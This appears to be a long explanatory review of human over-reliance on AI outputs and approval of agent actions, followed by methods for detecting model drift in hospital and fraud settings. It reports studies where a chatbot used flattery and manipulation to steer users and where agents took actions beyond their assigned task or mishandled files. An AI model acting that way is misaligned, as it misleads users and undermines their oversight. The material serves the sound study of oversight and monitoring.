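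Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed sessions with 14. Developers said that checking the code took up much of the time they had saved by generating it. In the survey, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. The first figure is hard to interpret by itself, since most developers have probably accepted a colleague's buggy code too. More usefully, those who said they read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, though this is a correlation between two self-reports.

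*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared developers who had an AI assistant with developers who did not. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This combination of worse work and greater confidence resembles the results of the film experiments, but coding models have improved a great deal since then.

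AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as running commands or sending emails, and often need a user's approval before each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of such approvals with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

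Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, because it published these results while replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. In real use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of individual requests, which could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. The same customers reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. People may find a plan easier to judge than a line of code, or they may care more about it.

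People are selective about which actions they approve when they can see what each will do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved these seven 40% of the time. They approved 88% of the unrequested calls to an airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of the public posts announcing that the user was travelling. They seem to have based their decisions more on whether an action looked harmful than on whether the task required it.

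Real incidents show some of the same problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists problems with user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give them enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such reports can't show how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when an agent does no damage.

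### What planted errors can show

Researchers who plant errors know which advice is wrong and can collect enough mistakes to study. They can also give two groups the same cases with different advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, so that the difference in results must come from the advice.

The result doesn't apply directly to ordinary work. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, and almost all the film answers were wrong. Such frequent errors might make people more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiments may underestimate the problem. On the other hand, physicians at work can examine the patient, ask a colleague and follow the case over several days, and they have much more at stake. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes, which may cluster in cases that people find difficult too.

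There is less evidence from ordinary use. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot from the notes of those who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This suggests that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't rule out occasional deference to a wrong answer, since a few such cases would hardly alter the notes as a whole.

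### Do fewer errors mean less harm?

Most of these studies used models that are no longer the strongest available. Qazi's physicians used ChatGPT-4o, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout for the physician study, and the film experiments used Step 3.5 Flash. The stronger models now in use make fewer mistakes on many of the same tasks, but people may also check their output less.

The number of errors that get through depends on both. If a system does N tasks, makes an error in a share e of them, and its users catch a share c of the errors, then

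$$\text{errors that get through} = N \times e \times (1-c)$$

Suppose a model writes the ward's notes, 10% of them contain a serious error, and nurses catch half of those errors. Out of 1,000 notes, 50 errors get through. A better model makes serious errors in 2% of notes, but the nurses relax and catch one in ten, so 18 get through. Even if the nurses caught none, 20 would get through, which is still fewer than before. But if they had been catching 95% of the old model's errors, only five would have got through before, and the better model would leave patients worse off.

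The catch rates in these studies are mostly far below 95%, so a large drop in errors should usually outweigh a loss of vigilance. That loss could still be substantial. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, some people had seen the model argue for the right answer in all four conversations. When it then argued for a wrong answer, their confidence shifted about 46 points towards that answer. The shift was about 23 points among people who had seen the model argue for the right answer in two of four conversations. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, so the estimates are rough, but they fit the idea that a good record makes the next error more persuasive.

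In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. When errors are rare, a larger share of a reviewer's objections are also mistaken. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the experts make 44 justified objections and 90 mistaken ones. If only ten are wrong, they make about four justified objections and 99 mistaken ones, and could easily conclude that the system is more reliable than they are.

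Better models also lead people to hand over more work. If a new model makes half as many errors per note, but a hospital uses it for three times as many notes and staff catch the same share of errors, 50% more errors will get through.

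## Which measures reduce over-reliance?

Organisations can try to raise the share of errors that users catch by intervening before users see an output, while they are looking at it, or after they have acted on it. Many of these measures make users less willing to accept a system's outputs in general, including correct ones.

A measure that reduces over-reliance can also make people reject so much good advice that they get fewer answers right overall. When the nurses disagreed with the ward's model about 100 patients, they accepted 49 of the model's 70 right answers and kept 12 of their own 30, for a total of 61. Suppose that with a new screen they keep 18 of their 30 right answers but accept only 42 of the model's 70. They now follow wrong advice 12 times instead of 18, but they get only 60 patients right. Because the model is right in 70 of the 100 disagreements, a measure that lowers acceptance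 of good advice by one percentage point must raise resistance to bad advice by more than 2.3 points (70 ÷ 30) to increase the total.

### Deciding before seeing the output

People who commit to an answer before seeing the system's can compare the two, and a disagreement may prompt a second look. Deciding first should also prevent anchoring, the tendency to adjust from the first figure one sees instead of starting afresh.

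Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge three defendants from witness testimony. A supposed AI system agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But in the first two cases, where the AI was right, 35.1% of those who judged before seeing its assessment got both right, compared with 63.2% of those who judged after.

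These figures mostly show that advice sways people, whether it is good or bad. The benefit of judging first mostly faded in the final decision, which matters more to an employer. When people could confirm or change their judgment after seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. Across both groups, only 25 of 150 people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright, but 67 retreated to a "medium" probability of guilt.

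Deciding first also takes time. A nurse would have to write a handover note before seeing the generated one, which removes the reason for generating it. The nurse could instead jot down the patient's main problems and current drugs before opening the generated note, but this would only help catch errors in those items.

Training has a weak record. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when the advice they received contained errors. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their choices, for example towards an overpriced hotel. Those briefed on these tactics beforehand flagged them more often but did not follow the chatbot's recommendations significantly less. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

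### Prompts that force a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three: making a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, having to click to see it, and waiting 30 seconds for it. Their 199 participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

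When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. Forcing raised accuracy on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI scored 49%. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. Three-quarters of the AI's suggestions were right, so these totals imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those questions from roughly 72% to 67%. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others.

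Newer experiments have mostly failed to repeat even this mixed success. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, but no group differed significantly from the control group. Participants nevertheless found the what-if prompt more helpful. The assumptions group's feedback was the most accurate in the raw figures but less accurate than the control group's after adjustment for individual differences.

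*AI Watchdog* tested a warning with and without a required reply. A second AI system monitored the conversation and displayed the warning when it detected manipulation. Unlike a 30-second wait, the warning showed people which message to doubt. The warning alone reduced the rate at which people followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but the reduction was no longer detectable when people had to write a reply to it. Perhaps writing the reply used up attention they needed for the chatbot's message, though the experiment did not measure attention.

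### Explanations and the wording of advice

Explanations should help people to see where a system has gone wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit, which suggests that an explanation will help if it makes an error easier to find. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* supports that idea with two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, and full explanations reduced it further. Judging whether a highlighted patch on an X-ray justifies a diagnosis takes much more expertise than adding up the lengths along a path, which may be why the highlighting in Jabbour's experiment did so little.

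If people can't easily check an explanation, they may take it as a sign that the system is competent. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations increased reliance on language models' answers, while sources made people more likely to reject wrong ones. But sources can also mislead people, as some misled the physicians using CORA.

A system can also describe a situation without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. Recommendations from a biased system led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions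 stayed unbiased. On the ward, this would mean displaying "high risk of deterioration" instead of "call the doctor now". However, people would probably also make less use of a system whose recommendations were better than their own judgment.

### A traffic light for each answer

The most direct test of a confidence signal for written medical advice is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, plus a numerical rating and a coloured light for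 each recommendation.

Both the rating and the light came from the average confidence of three language models. The registered plan from the Lahore University of Management Sciences lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. A red light meant their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange meant it was higher but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%. If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average 87% and produce a red light.

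Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large. If the score weights all six cases equally and the whole gain came from the three with errors, the gain on those three was about 15 points.

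An average of this kind can't show how much good advice physicians rejected because of an orange or red light. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, since every physician in the treatment group saw both. The benchmark figure could even increase over-reliance if it is high enough to reassure people. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that emphasising a system's risk of error helped more than emphasising its accuracy, even though "10% wrong" and "90% right" mean the same thing.

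The lights may work less well on a model's own mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was probably rating advice it would not have produced. In ordinary use, it would be rating errors it had just made. The other two models might make some of the same errors, since developers train language models on much of the same text.

Suppose the ward's language model makes serious errors in 100 of 1,000 notes, and nurses catch 50 of them without any signal. Three rating models then check every note, and each is completely confident in 20% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be confident in only 0.8% of the wrong notes (0.2³), so about one of the 100 will get a green light. But if all three share the original model's error in 15 of the 100, about 16 wrong notes will get a green light. If nurses then catch 90% of the errors marked red or orange but only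 5% of those marked green, they will miss about 24 errors.

Nurses miss half as many wrong notes with the lights as without them, so the lights are still worth having. But nurses catch only about one of the 16 errors marked green, and they would have caught about eight without the lights. At these catch rates, the lights would stop helping if about 47 of the 100 wrong notes got a green light. A hospital therefore needs to test the lights on the model's real mistakes. It could also add a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as comparing each dose with the prescription record.

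### Paying for right answers

Money gives people a reason to check the AI's advice. In three of their film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants $0.10 for each right answer, deducted $0.10 for each wrong one, and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". The second of these added a reminder of the terms at every question, and the third also displayed the AI's advice automatically.

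| | Right answers with AI, unpaid → paid | "I don't know" with AI, unpaid → paid | "I don't know" without AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms stated once | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 21% |
| Reminder at every question | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 41% |
| Reminder, advice shown automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 39% |

Payment also made people consult the AI less when they had a choice. In the experiment with reminders, paid participants consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. But paid participants with AI still gave fewer right answers than paid participants without it, who were right 27% to 33% of the time.

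Payment had a limited effect because people decided whether to answer based on how confident they felt. Under these terms, anyone who is more than 50% sure should answer. In the first of the three experiments, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, so answering seemed worthwhile, but they were right 17% of the time and lost about six cents a question.

Stronger incentives can make people rely too little on AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) measured how often people accepted an AI's suggestion without trying the problem themselves. A static bonus reduced this from 50.5% to 13.0%, and a dynamic bonus, available only some of the time, reduced it to 19.9%. But reliance also fell on problems where the AI outperformed people, from 73.4% to 29.7% with the static bonus and 52.3% with the dynamic one. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) found that people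 made better use of AI advice when each wrong answer reduced their bonus, but in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy neither reduced over-reliance nor raised overall accuracy.

### Second readers, audits and planted errors

A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, provided the two work independently. If 100 notes each contain an error and each reader catches half of the errors they see, 25 get through. If the second reader sees the first one's signature, relaxes and catches only a tenth of what is left, 45 get through. The first reader may also relax, knowing that someone else will check, which may be why pairs in Skitka's simulator did no better than people working alone. Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second should help, but a second check of 1,000 notes takes about 117 hours at seven minutes a note.

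An audit takes less time because it covers only a sample. Thoroughly checking 100 randomly chosen notes takes about 12 hours and gives an estimate of how many errors reach the next shift. It also gives staff feedback they would otherwise lack. However, an audit doesn't catch errors in notes outside the sample, and it may catch those in sampled notes too late to help the patients.

Planting errors in a set of outputs allows the catch rate to be measured directly, because the total number of planted errors is known. The set should also include correct outputs, as the tasks used by Ghosh and colleagues did, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If nurses catch 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%.

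A hospital should base planted errors on mistakes its model has made, because obvious errors would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. It must also prevent any false dose from reaching a patient, for instance by removing it as soon as the nurse signs the note. Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

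### Is it enough to require human oversight?

Many policies on automated decisions require a person to review the system's output. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such requirements can do harm. People cannot perform the oversight these policies require, so the algorithm's errors and biases remain. The presence of a reviewer also creates a false sense of security, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms with less scrutiny and avoid accountability for the damage.

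Officials in Catalonia seem to over-rely on RisCanvi, a system that assesses whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend. These figures suggest over-reliance but don't prove it, because the 18% applies only to the high-risk group, while the 3.2% covers all assessments, most of which could be correct. To tell whether officials are overseeing the system, we would need to know how often they disagree with it when it is wrong.

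The main reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions. According to Agudo and colleagues, reviewers need the skills, motivation and time to assess the output, and they must be able to overrule it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's output, and gives early evidence that both the organisation of the work and the design of the software matter. No change to the screen will make up for a workload of 120 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves an official four minutes for each.

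Green accepts that effective oversight might be a reasonable compromise between an algorithm's benefits and its risks, so the disagreement is largely about evidence. The experiments support Green's view of oversight as organisations usually arrange it, where a person sees the output first and can simply approve it. They also show that a well-designed warning can help, although the gains are modest and come from short studies. An agency that relies on human review should therefore have to show how many errors its reviewers catch under their normal workload. If they catch 30% of planted errors, the agency should judge the system assuming that 70% of errors will get through.

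## Why does an accurate predictor become inaccurate, and how is the change noticed?

In testing, the example ward's model flagged 80 of every 100 patients who would deteriorate. That figure depends on the patients, equipment and treatments of the test period. If any of these change, the model could flag only 60 of every 100 without anything looking different on the nurses' screens.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how often models get worse with age. They paired each of 32 datasets from hospital operations, airlines, finance and weather with four standard types of model. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and divided the later error by the error at training time. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. All the models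 were reasonably accurate at the start, and the researchers excluded any dataset with an abrupt change in the quantity being predicted.

Vela and colleagues found that some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to degrade, but a linear model stayed accurate throughout. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. That seems too strong, because a quantity can look stable on a chart while its relationship to the inputs slowly changes. Their results do show that the same change in the world can make one model much less accurate and barely affect another.

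A model that loses accuracy faster can still be the better choice. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image models on yearbook photographs taken after their training data ended. ConvNeXt-S had a worse decay score than MLP-S, a simple network (9.2% against 7.1%), but averaged higher accuracy on these later photographs (70.6% against 62.3%).

### Three ways the data can change

The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of inputs X and outcome Y occurs. It can be split in two ways:

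$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

On the ward, P(X) is the mix of patients, and P(Y|X) is the risk that a patient with particular readings will deteriorate. P(Y) is the overall rate of deterioration, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of readings among patients who deteriorate and among those who don't.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a service for elderly people. The ward's patients are now older, but an 80-year-old with given readings is at the same risk as before. The model may still become less accurate, because its training data included few patients of that age.

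Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a new strain of an illness, which changes what a given set of symptoms means. Suppose a new strain reaches the ward and causes some patients with only slightly abnormal readings to deteriorate. The model still flags 150 patients in 1,000, and 80 of them still deteriorate. But among the 850 unflagged patients, 40 now deteriorate instead of 20. Sensitivity has fallen from 80% (80 of 100) to 67% (80 of 120).

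Label shift is a change in P(Y), usually with P(X|Y) unchanged. Suppose deteriorations on the ward fall from 10% of patients to 4% after a bad winter ends. Patients who deteriorate look the same as before, and so do the others, so sensitivity is still 80% and specificity is still 92.2%. The positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times P(Y)}{\text{sensitivity} \times P(Y) + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - P(Y))}$$

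With P(Y) at 4%, this gives 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.0747), or 30%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% deteriorate | 4% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 32 |
| False alarms | 70 | 75 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 8 |
| Positive predictive value | 53.3% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 91.7% |

Seven in ten flags are now false alarms, and nurses may start ignoring all flags. The model's accuracy has still gone up slightly, because more patients are easy cases who were never going to deteriorate. A manager who watches only accuracy would think the model had improved.

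The hospital can correct for this shift without retraining the model. The model still ranks patients as well as it did, but its scores are too high. The odds of deterioration across the ward have fallen from 10:90 to 4:96, a factor of 0.375, so the hospital can convert each score to odds and multiply by 0.375. A score of 30% becomes about 14%.

The three types overlap, as Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. In this example, the risk attached to a given score has changed, so label shift has also changed P(Y|X), and the mix of readings has changed too. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A hospital can rescale the scores after a label shift and may need more data on the new patients after a covariate shift, but for the new strain it needs a model that has learned a new rule.

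### Where the changes come from

Many changes begin with an ordinary decision by someone who isn't thinking about the model. A hospital that merges with its neighbour gets a new patient population. If it starts sending stable patients home a day earlier, the patients left on the ward are sicker on average. New equipment can change the inputs, as when a new blood analyser reads 10% higher than the old one for the same sample.

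A new coding practice can change the recorded outcome without any change in the patients. If the hospital used to record a deterioration only when a patient went to intensive care, and now also counts urgent calls to a doctor, the recorded rate will rise immediately. The model will seem to miss more patients, although it still makes predictions in the same way.

In fraud detection, some of the people who generate the data are trying to defeat the model. Khan and Sadaoui describe fraudsters moving from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots, while honest buyers adopt new payment methods such as mobile wallets. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes evasion attacks, in which fraudsters make their transactions look legitimate, from poisoning attacks, in which they corrupt the data used to train the next model. Diseases don't adapt to a hospital's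 model in this way, but using the model can change outcomes, for instance when a flag leads to treatment.

These changes happen at different speeds. Cerqueira and colleagues define a drift by its start and end points. In a sudden drift the two coincide, as when a laboratory switches analysers. In a gradual drift the old and new patterns coexist for a time, as when doctors adopt a new treatment one by one. Cerqueira and colleagues call a drift incremental when a single pattern changes continuously, as when a town's population slowly ages.

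Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of seasonal demand in supply chains, and *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes fraud that surges every year around Black Friday. Retraining can backfire here, since a model trained only on winter patients will be out of date by summer. In Vela's experiments, a weather model trained on three months of data had a stronger yearly cycle in its errors, with higher peaks, than the same model trained on a full year. But more data isn't always better, because a longer history also contains more outdated cases.

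### When the data feed is broken

Sometimes the data are wrong even though the patients haven't changed. A faulty connection might send every temperature as 37.0°C, or a software update might report some blood sugar results in different units. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, call this data corruption. It changes the model's inputs but not the relationship the model ought to learn. Retraining on such data is a mistake, because the new model learns to work with the fault and will be wrong again once someone repairs the feed.

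Changed equipment can be harder to classify, and the right response depends on whether the old readings will come back. If a new analyser will always read 10% higher, the hospital has to adapt to it, preferably by converting the readings to the old scale. If a broken sensor is sending zeros, the hospital should repair it.

Data corruption and concept drift both raise a model's error rate, so the error rate alone can't distinguish them. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore check the inputs directly and treat the data as corrupt if the mean or variance of any monitored input moves more than three standard deviations from its usual value, if too many values are missing, or if an input freezes at one value. They had to give each input its own limit for freezing because some inputs, such as a measurement that stays at zero all season, are naturally constant for long periods.

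The check works well on crude faults. When the researchers replaced inputs with random values, it caught 99.9% of the corrupted cases and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It caught only 0.5% of cases with a subtler fault, which the researchers designed to evade it by changing the units in part of the data and introducing some missing values.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The quickest way to look for drift is to compare recent inputs with those from the test period, because this requires no outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital divides an input into bands, and compares the share of patients in each band at testing, e, with the share now, a:

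$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

The PSI is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the new service for elderly people changes the ages on the ward as follows:

| Age | At testing | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30% | 15% | 0.10 |
| 50 to 69 | 40% | 30% | 0.03 |
| 70 and over | 30% | 55% | 0.15 |

The PSI is 0.28. Financial firms often treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov points out that this threshold is a rule of thumb with no known error rate.

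The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares an input's old and new values without grouping them into bands. For every value, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new cases, and takes the largest gap. At testing, 70% of patients were younger than 70, and now 45% are, so the gap is at least 0.25. With 1,000 patients in each group, a gap above about 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

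Both methods can raise alarms about harmless changes. With 100,000 patients in each group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold falls to about 0.006, so the test will detect differences far too small to matter. Testing many inputs also produces more false alarms. A hospital that tests 52 inputs every day at the 5% level should expect two or three a day even when nothing has changed. Even a large, real shift may not reduce accuracy, since the model might predict just as well for older patients. Vela and colleagues found that a model of patient traffic kept nearly the same error for several years while its data drifted downwards.

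More seriously, input monitoring can't detect concept drift if the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. The model's scores depend only on the inputs, so their distribution doesn't change either. When the new strain arrives on the ward, the readings, the scores and the number of flags can all stay the same while the number of missed patients doubles.

Solozobov demonstrated both problems with 590,540 online transactions covering 182 days. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored the next five 30-day periods for changes in its inputs, scores and confidence. The monitoring detected a change in all five periods when he added random noise to three of the 52 inputs. It detected none when he left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the fraud as legitimate, although the recorded fraud rate had dropped to 0.2% by the end.

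The second result was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the labels. The first is less of a success than it seems, because the monitoring detected a change that did not harm the model's performance. The noise added in the first period was mild, yet the measure of input drift immediately reached its worst possible value. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

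### Watching the error rate

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can check directly whether the model is making more mistakes. The difficulty is to tell a lasting rise from a run of bad luck. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) keeps a running error rate p after i cases, along with its standard error:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min.

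The ward's model is wrong about 90 of 1,000 patients. If p + s is lowest after the first 1,000, p_min is 9% and s_min is 0.9%, so DDM signals drift when p + s reaches about 11.7%. If the error rate then doubles to 18%, DDM signals drift after about 260 more patients. If the model had already run for 10,000 patients, detection would take about 680 more, because the longer record of good predictions dilutes the new errors.

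DDM could miss both of the ward's earlier problems. The overall error rate falls when deteriorations drop to 4%, and it rises only from 9% to 11% when the new strain doubles the number of missed patients. That rise normally won't reach the 11.7% line, however many patients follow. The hospital would do better to track missed patients and false alarms separately, because the new strain raises the share of deteriorating patients the model misses from 20% to 33%.

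The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the distance between consecutive errors, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. Khan and Sadaoui explain that EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average distance, then divides the sum by its highest value so far. A ratio below 0.95 is treated as a warning, and one below 0.90 as drift. They recommend EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but EDDM is more sensitive to noise.

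The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far each new value lies above the running average, after subtracting a small allowance δ:

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (x_i - \bar{x}_i - \delta)$$

It raises an alarm when this sum rises more than a chosen amount λ above its lowest point. For the ward, x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. With δ at 0.01 and λ at 20, a doubling of the error rate after 1,000 patients would trigger an alarm after about 290 more on average. A lower λ would trigger the alarm earlier but also cause more false alarms. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) criticises the test for depending on hand-tuned thresholds. It also notes that DDM suits right-or-wrong answers better than predictions of a quantity, where someone must first decide how large an error counts as wrong.

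ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows while results are stable and shrinks after a change, which keeps old results from diluting new ones and delaying detection, as they do in DDM.

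Drift detectors are hard to compare because nobody knows exactly when drift began in most real data. Cerqueira and colleagues dealt with this by shuffling seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserting changes at known points. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a set period around the change. Of the 14 detectors tested, SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best across the different types of drift. Tuning each detector on other datasets gave better results than using its default settings. However, shuffling also removed seasonal patterns, so the results provide little evidence about how many false alarms a detector would raise during normal seasonal changes.

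### What happens while the outcomes are unknown

All these error-based methods have to wait for outcomes. In card fraud, customers may take days or weeks to report a charge they didn't make. In clinical prediction the wait can be months or years.

Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish measures by how recent their data can be. Those calculated from inputs alone can use data up to the "live edge", the present time t, while those that require outcomes can use data only up to the "label frontier", t − τ, where τ is the label delay. For example, a check for frozen temperature readings can include today's patients, but an accuracy check can include only patients seen at least τ ago.

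Suppose the ward sees 1,000 patients a month and its coding office confirms each outcome 30 days later. The model's error rate doubles on 1 March. DDM receives its first affected case on 31 March and signals drift about eight days later. By then the ward has used the faulty model on roughly 1,260 patients. A better detector might signal the drift a few days sooner, but it would still receive each outcome 30 days late.

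One way to fill the gap is to estimate accuracy from the model's own scores. If the scores are calibrated, a patient with a score of 30% counts as 0.3 of an expected deterioration. The hospital can then estimate sensitivity without knowing any outcomes:

$$\text{estimated sensitivity} = \frac{\text{sum of scores among flagged patients}}{\text{sum of scores among all patients}}$$

On the example ward, the scores add up to 80 among flagged patients and 20 among the rest, which gives an estimate of 80%. The method can work well after a covariate shift if the scores are also calibrated for the new patients. It fails after concept drift. When the new strain arrives, the scores don't change, so the estimate stays at 80% while the true figure is 67%. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically become too optimistic just when an organisation most needs them.

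Label shift is easier to handle, because the hospital can work out the new rate of deterioration, P(Y), from the share of patients flagged. If sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the flagged share is 0.8 × P(Y) + 0.078 × (1 − P(Y)). When the flagged share drops from 15% to 10.7%, P(Y) must have dropped to about 4%. But the calculation assumes that only label shift has occurred. If the flags fell because a sensor broke, the estimate would be meaningless, however precise it looked.

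Comparing several models can also help reveal a change, since a new pattern may make their predictions differ. But models trained on the same old data may all make the same mistake. Another option is to check predictions against the outcomes that arrive early, but these may not be typical. For example, the frauds that customers report within a week are probably the easiest to spot.

The most reliable remedy is to obtain some true labels sooner. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose labelling a small random sample of recent cases and calculating an upper limit on the current error rate. The limit is the error rate in the sample plus a margin for chance. For a single check on n cases at 95% confidence, a simple margin is

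$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

If a sample of 200 cases contains 9% errors, the true error rate is probably no higher than 17.7%. With the same error rate in a sample of 1,000, the limit falls to 12.9%. Someone who checks repeatedly needs a wider margin, because each check is another chance to be misled. In the proposed system, the model stays in use if the limit is acceptable. Otherwise, people take over the decisions while the operator considers stronger measures.

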